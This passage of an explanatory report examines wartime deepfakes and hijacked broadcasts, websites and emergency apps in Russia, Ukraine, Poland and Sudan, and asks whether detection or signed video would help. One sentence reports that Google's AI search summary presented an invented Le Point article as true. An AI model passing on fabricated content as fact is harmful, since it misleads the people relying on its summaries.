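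Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, looked for this kind of doubt in tweets from the first months of the full-scale war. They gathered 4,869 tweets from 2022 that mentioned deepfakes together with Zelensky, Putin or Ukraine, and analysed the 1,231 left after removing duplicates, bare news links and other unsuitable posts. Sixty tweets called real media fake, while only eleven correctly exposed a deepfake. In one genuine video, a visual glitch made Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone, and many users took this as proof that the video was a deepfake.

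Twomey and colleagues counted 28 tweets, posted a year before the Mir broadcast, that suggested hacking Russian news stations or televisions to show a deepfake of Putin. The idea was therefore already in circulation, though the tweets do not help identify the intruders.

The study provides little evidence about Russian audiences. It excluded tweets in Russian and Ukrainian, and its search found only people who used the word "deepfake", so it would have missed anyone who believed a fake was real.

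*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examined reactions to disputed recordings in Sudan's civil war. In one AI-generated recording, the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Of 106 popular comments under a post sharing it, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. Only about a tenth of the reasons commenters gave for their distrust concerned AI. They more often objected to the person who had posted the recording.

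The other was a leaked recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol, who tried to exploit the liar's dividend by saying that the authentic recording was AI-generated. Of 105 comments on his statement, 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% believed him.

The same excuse worked better in Sudan. Supporters of the Sudanese army spread a rumour that the commander of the rival Rapid Support Forces, known as Hemedti, was dead and that later footage of him was fake. In a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, which Mohamed cites, 378 people had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour, and only 52.6% of them believed it was real.

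Mohamed took the comments from the most-liked replies, so they do not represent Sudanese opinion. The "distrust" label also covered doubts about the story as well as the recording. Still, commenters seem to have relied heavily on who was speaking and whether the story suited their politics. On 5 June the speech aired on an official Russian broadcaster, which would have encouraged many listeners to believe it. They also had no caption or replies to read, and had to decide within minutes whether their region was under attack.

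## How it compares with other fake wartime messages

Almost fifteen months before the fake address, hackers broke into a Ukrainian television channel to spread a fake message of surrender from Volodymyr Zelensky. That attack is the closest precedent for the one on Mir because in both cases hackers broke into a national broadcaster and imitated a wartime president.

### The Zelensky surrender video

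Ukrainian officials had anticipated a deepfake of Zelensky surrendering. On 2 March 2022, in the first week of the full-scale invasion, Ukraine's land forces asked their Facebook followers to imagine him announcing a surrender on television, and told them that this would be a deepfake. The country's military intelligence agency released a video with a similar warning that month. The Facebook post is quoted in a press report archived in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

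On 16 March hackers took over the news ticker on the national channel Ukraine 24 and ran messages made to look as if they came from Zelensky. The messages urged Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons, and claimed that he had fled Kyiv after failing to take the Donbas, DFRLab reported. The station confirmed the hack and blamed "enemy hackers", according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022).

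A video with the same message came out that day. It ran for about a minute and showed a fake Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers put it on the station's website, where it stayed only briefly, and a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel posted a copy. The copy's metadata shows a creation time two hours before the upload, though that may only be when someone saved the copy.

Ukraine 24's viewers probably read the false surrender in a hacked ticker but did not see the forged video on air. A DFRLab article describes the ticker on television and the video on websites, and Michigan Public gives the same account, although a caption in the DFRLab article says the video "aired on a hacked Ukrainian 24 newscast". At Mir, the intruders got both the voice and the picture on air.

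Zelensky replied with a video on Telegram, calling the messages a childish provocation and saying Ukrainians did not plan to lay down any arms. Viewers had already noticed that the accent in the fake video was wrong and that the head and voice seemed unnatural. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the fake video, but it kept spreading on the Russian social network VKontakte, where some commenters guessed that Zelensky had posted it in desperation and then changed his mind.

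DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* reports that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels later admitted the video was fake but boasted that it had persuaded some Ukrainian troops to surrender. The article gives no evidence that any did. According to the press report in the AI Incident Database, nobody had claimed responsibility for the hack or the video.

Many people recognised the crude Zelensky surrender video as fake on sight. Boháček and Farid tested the winning program from a large public deepfake-detection competition on this one short video, and it classified only 1.7% of the clips correctly. Their own model of Zelensky's expressions and gestures classified all of them correctly.

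Within days a deepfake of Putin was circulating too. Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender* reports that the Ukrainian activist Serhii Sternenko shared a video in which Putin seemed to announce a surrender, then admitted it was fake and praised it as better work than the Zelensky one. The forger had taken a genuine Kremlin video from 21 February 2022 and altered the mouth. DW's *The deepfakes in the disinformation war* traced a fake Putin announcement of a peace deal to the same footage, and may be describing the same video. Forgers could therefore already fake Putin's voice and face in March 2022, and the attack on Mir differed in using a national broadcaster to spread the fake.

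### The Crocus interview and the Polish mobilisation story

Sometimes a broadcaster airs a fake itself. On 22 March 2024, gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow. ISIS-K, a branch of Islamic State, claimed the attack, but Putin accused Kyiv of trying to help the gunmen escape. The Russian channel NTV then showed a fake Ukrainian television interview in which Oleksii Danilov, a senior Ukrainian security official, seemed to say Moscow was "having a lot of fun".

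Danilov had not appeared on the programme. DFRLab found that someone had stitched together two of his interviews and added a fake voice, and Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, confirmed that the voice was AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 656* also lists Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, among those harmed and describes the clip as imitating more than one official, but DFRLab mentions only Danilov.

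NTV, which belongs to the state-controlled energy company Gazprom, aired the clip without being hacked. The clip supported what Putin was already saying about the attack. It is unclear whether NTV's editors knew it was fake, but this made little difference to viewers because the interview, like the fake address, came from a familiar news channel.

The Polish case was closer in subject to the fake address. On 31 May 2024, hackers published a false story on the website of the Polish Press Agency, the state news agency. It said Prime Minister Donald Tusk was calling for 200,000 people, including ordinary civilians, to be mobilised to join the fight in Ukraine by 1 July. The agency removed the story after eight minutes, but it reappeared and had to be removed again, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian hack leads to false news agency story about Polish mobilization*.

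The hackers didn't need a recording of Tusk because readers expect text from a news agency. The Polish government said the attacker was most likely linked to the Kremlin, and officials connected the story to the upcoming European Parliament elections. The story was online for only eight minutes, which probably limited the harm, but that is long enough for a newsroom to copy an urgent story.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

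Hijackers don't always try to fool their audience. A source in Ukrainian military intelligence told The Kyiv Independent that "cyber partisans" inside Russia took over a television provider on 24 August 2025, Ukraine's Independence Day, and showed war footage on 116 channels at once. The footage covered Russian losses, fuel shortages and strikes on oil refineries. The source also said the hackers had locked out the provider's administrators to make the broadcast harder to stop.

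The newspaper could not verify any of this, and the source had an incentive to make the operation sound impressive. Even so, the source claimed only that at least 50,000 people had seen more than three hours of footage. The number of channels in such a report can make the audience seem larger than it was.

Fakes on social media have drawn larger audiences. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes in which two Ukrainian lawmakers seemed to favour surrender and peace talks. The videos had about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), a gen-ai.news summary of research by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard. The summary does not name the lawmakers or explain how NewsGuard counted the views.

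An AI-generated video of a Ukrainian soldier, posted on Facebook on 7 May 2026, passed 915,000 views, Euromaidan Press reported. The soldier said he had not been home for two years and asked whether his sacrifice was necessary. Such a video is harder to rebut than a fake presidential address because the soldier does not exist, so no real person can come forward and deny it.

Other forgers borrow the name of a news outlet. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) reports that NewsGuard counted 906 fake reports published under the names of 163 real outlets between March 2023 and September 2026, and linked them to three pro-Kremlin campaigns. Some used the cloned voice of one of the outlet's reporters. NewsGuard's own report, *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, gives the increase over the last year as 850 percent in its title. Wannenmacher's *Russische Medienfälschungen*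 (2026) cites a NewsGuard case in which Google's AI-written search summary presented an invented article attributed to the French magazine *Le Point* as true three days later.

Russian soldiers have also made fakes that may have been meant partly for their own commanders. The Financial Times reported on 9 November 2026 that units were using AI videos to falsely claim they had captured Ukrainian towns, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, identified 35 videos that were probably generated or altered with AI. In one from Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region, a flag suddenly seems attached to its pole by the opposite edge.

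Daniel Mealie, who works on satellite and map evidence at the institute, thought individual units had made the videos on their own initiative, but Russia's defence ministry reposted several of them. As with NTV, the fakes gained authority from an official outlet that had not been hacked.

The most recent hijackings used emergency apps instead of radio or television. Late on 1 November 2026, Kyiv residents received false warnings of radiation, a chemical threat and street fighting from Air Alert, an app with 6.6 million active users that warns of Russian missiles and drones. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* that the alerts looked genuine and came with the app's familiar voice. The authorities had warned of a large Russian strike in the coming days, so people were already expecting an attack, as they had been on 5 June 2023.

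One message revealed the hack by greeting users in Russian with "Hi!" and telling them not to worry because "the Oreshnik is coming", according to Meduza's *Emergency alert apps hacked in Russia and Ukraine* (2026). The Oreshnik is a Russian missile that can carry nuclear warheads. The message also linked to the Telegram channel of Hitcore Corp, a previously unknown group that claimed the hack. Ukraine's air force quickly told people to ignore the alerts, and the developers switched off notifications.

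Hours later a Kyiv-based group called DC8044 claimed to have hacked the app of Russia's Emergency Situations Ministry. Users of the app read that nuclear warheads had been launched at Russia and that they should stock up on food and take shelter in basements. The ministry confirmed the hack on 2 November. DC8044 published technical details of the break-in, but nobody has offered such evidence for the attack on Mir.

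### The imitation and the channel

| Case | Who was imitated | AI shown? | Route to the audience | What people were told to do | Correction | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine 24, March 2022 | Zelensky | Yes, in the video | Hijacked ticker and website | Stop fighting | Same day, by Zelensky and the station | No known claim |
| Mir, June 2023 | Putin | No | Hijacked television and radio | Leave three border regions | Same day, by the Kremlin and Mir | No known claim |
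| NTV, March 2024 | Danilov | Yes, in the voice | The channel's own programme | Nothing | By outside fact-checkers | Pro-Kremlin sources, according to DFRLab |
| Polish Press Agency, May 2024 | Nobody, though the story cited Tusk | No | Hijacked news website | Prepare to be called up | First removed after eight minutes | Poland suspected a Kremlin-linked attacker |
| Russian television provider, August 2025 | Nobody | No | 116 hijacked channels, reportedly | Nothing reported | Not reported | "Cyber partisans", according to a Ukrainian source |
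| Ukrainian lawmakers, August 2026 | Two lawmakers | Yes | Telegram | Support surrender or talks | By NewsGuard | Makers not identified |
| Air Alert, November 2026 | The warning service | No | Hijacked app | Beware of nuclear and other threats | Quickly, by the air force | Claimed by Hitcore Corp |
| Russian ministry's app, November 2026 | The warning service | No | Hijacked app | Take shelter | By the next day, by the ministry | Claimed by DC8044 |

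In the first few minutes, the channel that carries a fake message probably matters more than how well the message imitates a politician. The hackers in Poland, those who attacked the two apps, and those behind the false air-raid warnings on Russian radio in February 2023 didn't use any politician's voice or face. Their messages looked credible because they arrived where people expected real ones. The Putin surrender video of 2022 imitated him fairly well but didn't appear on such a channel, and the man who shared it soon said it was fake.

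The imitation of Putin's voice still made the fake address more believable. Russians had heard Putin himself order the partial mobilisation of 2022, so they would have expected him, rather than a newsreader, to announce martial law. The imitation also made Mir's interruption of its programmes seem less strange.

None of these cases clearly separates the two effects. The Zelensky video was crude, officials had warned people about it, and he denied it almost at once, so it might have failed even if Ukraine 24 had shown it in full. Hijacked broadcasts also don't necessarily reach more people than social media does. The invented soldier on Facebook got far more views than the 50,000 viewers claimed for the August 2025 hijacking, although a view on Facebook may last only a second or two.

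It used to be difficult to both break into a network and make a convincing fake. Fortune (2022) pointed out that people who can hack a computer network do not necessarily know how to make a deepfake, and guessed that only a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing one. That guess was soon out of date as the tools improved, and the break-in is now probably the harder part.

How readily a fake message is corrected depends heavily on who controls the channel. Intruders had broken into Mir, Ukraine 24 and the Polish agency, which all wanted them out and quickly said so. NTV and the Russian defence ministry had less reason to withdraw the material, because they had chosen to show it and it suited the official account of events.

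Quick exposure may be less common than the table suggests, because the table includes only cases that somebody noticed. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Zelensky video, *Incident 198*, rests on nine press reports. DFRLab describes its survey of AI fakes in the war, which runs to April 2024, as "by no means an exhaustive list". A fake that nobody exposed would not appear in either, and a small station might never report a hijacking. These cases can show how such attacks work, but not how often they succeed.

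### Whether the expected threat arrived

Raza (2026) argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that researchers spent years preparing for the wrong kind of deepfake. Of 389 papers on detection methods published from 2017 to 2025, 71% dealt with video of public figures. But Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding any major election in 2024, including those in the United States, India and Britain. The harm that grew came from fake intimate images and scams using cloned voices.

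The fake address fits this argument fairly well. Although it imitated a head of state on national television at a dangerous moment, there is still no evidence of mass panic. Officials exposed it within hours without needing detection software, just as journalists and ordinary users, in Raza's account, caught most of the election fakes. DFRLab took a similar view of the war in April 2024, judging that AI videos had not yet fooled a broad audience and that older methods, such as showing real footage in a false context, worked at least as well.

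But deciding an election is a demanding test and a poor one for wartime fakes. Voters usually have days to hear a correction, whereas a false evacuation order could put people on a shelled road within half an hour, too soon for a correction that evening to help them. Raza's incident data also come mostly from English-language and Western sources, which are less likely to record what happened in a Russian border town.

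Raza limits the claim to video and writes that the political fakes that plausibly affected a result were audio. The best-known example is a fake recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka that circulated just before the September 2023 election, during the media's pre-election silence. Half of the attack on Mir was also audio, so radio listeners couldn't check the speaker's mouth or wrinkles for signs of a fake.

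Raza accepts that a threat may still arrive after a decade of waiting, and answers the objection that detection research prevented the disaster by saying that nobody has produced a record of dangerous fakes that detectors stopped. That is a reasonable answer for elections. In the war, though, the cases from 2026 suggest that political deepfakes did arrive, as a steady supply of mostly flawed videos, but no single fake has been documented changing the course of events.

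### What signed official video could do

If detectors are unreliable, governments could prove which recordings are genuine. A publisher's software calculates a short digital fingerprint of the video, which changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. C2PA, a technical standard for this purpose, defines how to attach signed information about a file's origin and editing history.

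Digitally signing official videos would work well against a fake like the 2022 Putin surrender. If the Kremlin had signed its original video, the signature would no longer have matched once the forger changed the mouth. Journalists could also have checked a recording of the fake address and found no valid Kremlin signature. But a missing signature proves little by itself, since social networks and messaging apps often re-encode videos and can strip out the signature. Its absence is a warning only if people know that every genuine address carries one and can check for it.

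A signature also doesn't show whether the content is true. NTV could have validly signed the Danilov interview, and the defence ministry could have validly signed the flag videos, because those organisations published them.

Signed video would not have helped someone listening in a car on 5 June. An ordinary FM radio turns the incoming signal into sound, with no signed file to examine and no way to check a key. A driver hearing about an invasion could hardly have stopped to look up the original on the Kremlin's website. Raza makes the same point about scam calls, where a parent hears what sounds like their daughter and has no signature to verify.

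Signatures could still protect the radio station's own equipment. A transmitter could reject any programme feed that the studio had not signed, which would stop an intruder who replaced the signal before it reached the transmitter. This would not stop an intruder who had entered the studio's playout server, if the server signed whatever it sent out. Nobody has established how the intruders reached Mir's audience, so it is impossible to tell whether signatures would have kept the fake address off the air.

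A second source of information would have helped the driver more. After the app hacks in November 2026, Kyiv's authorities said the city's separate app still worked, and Russia's Emergency Situations Ministry said it would continue to send warnings by siren, loudspeaker, text message, television and radio. Hackers would find it hard to take over all of these at once, although in 2023 they took over both television and radio.
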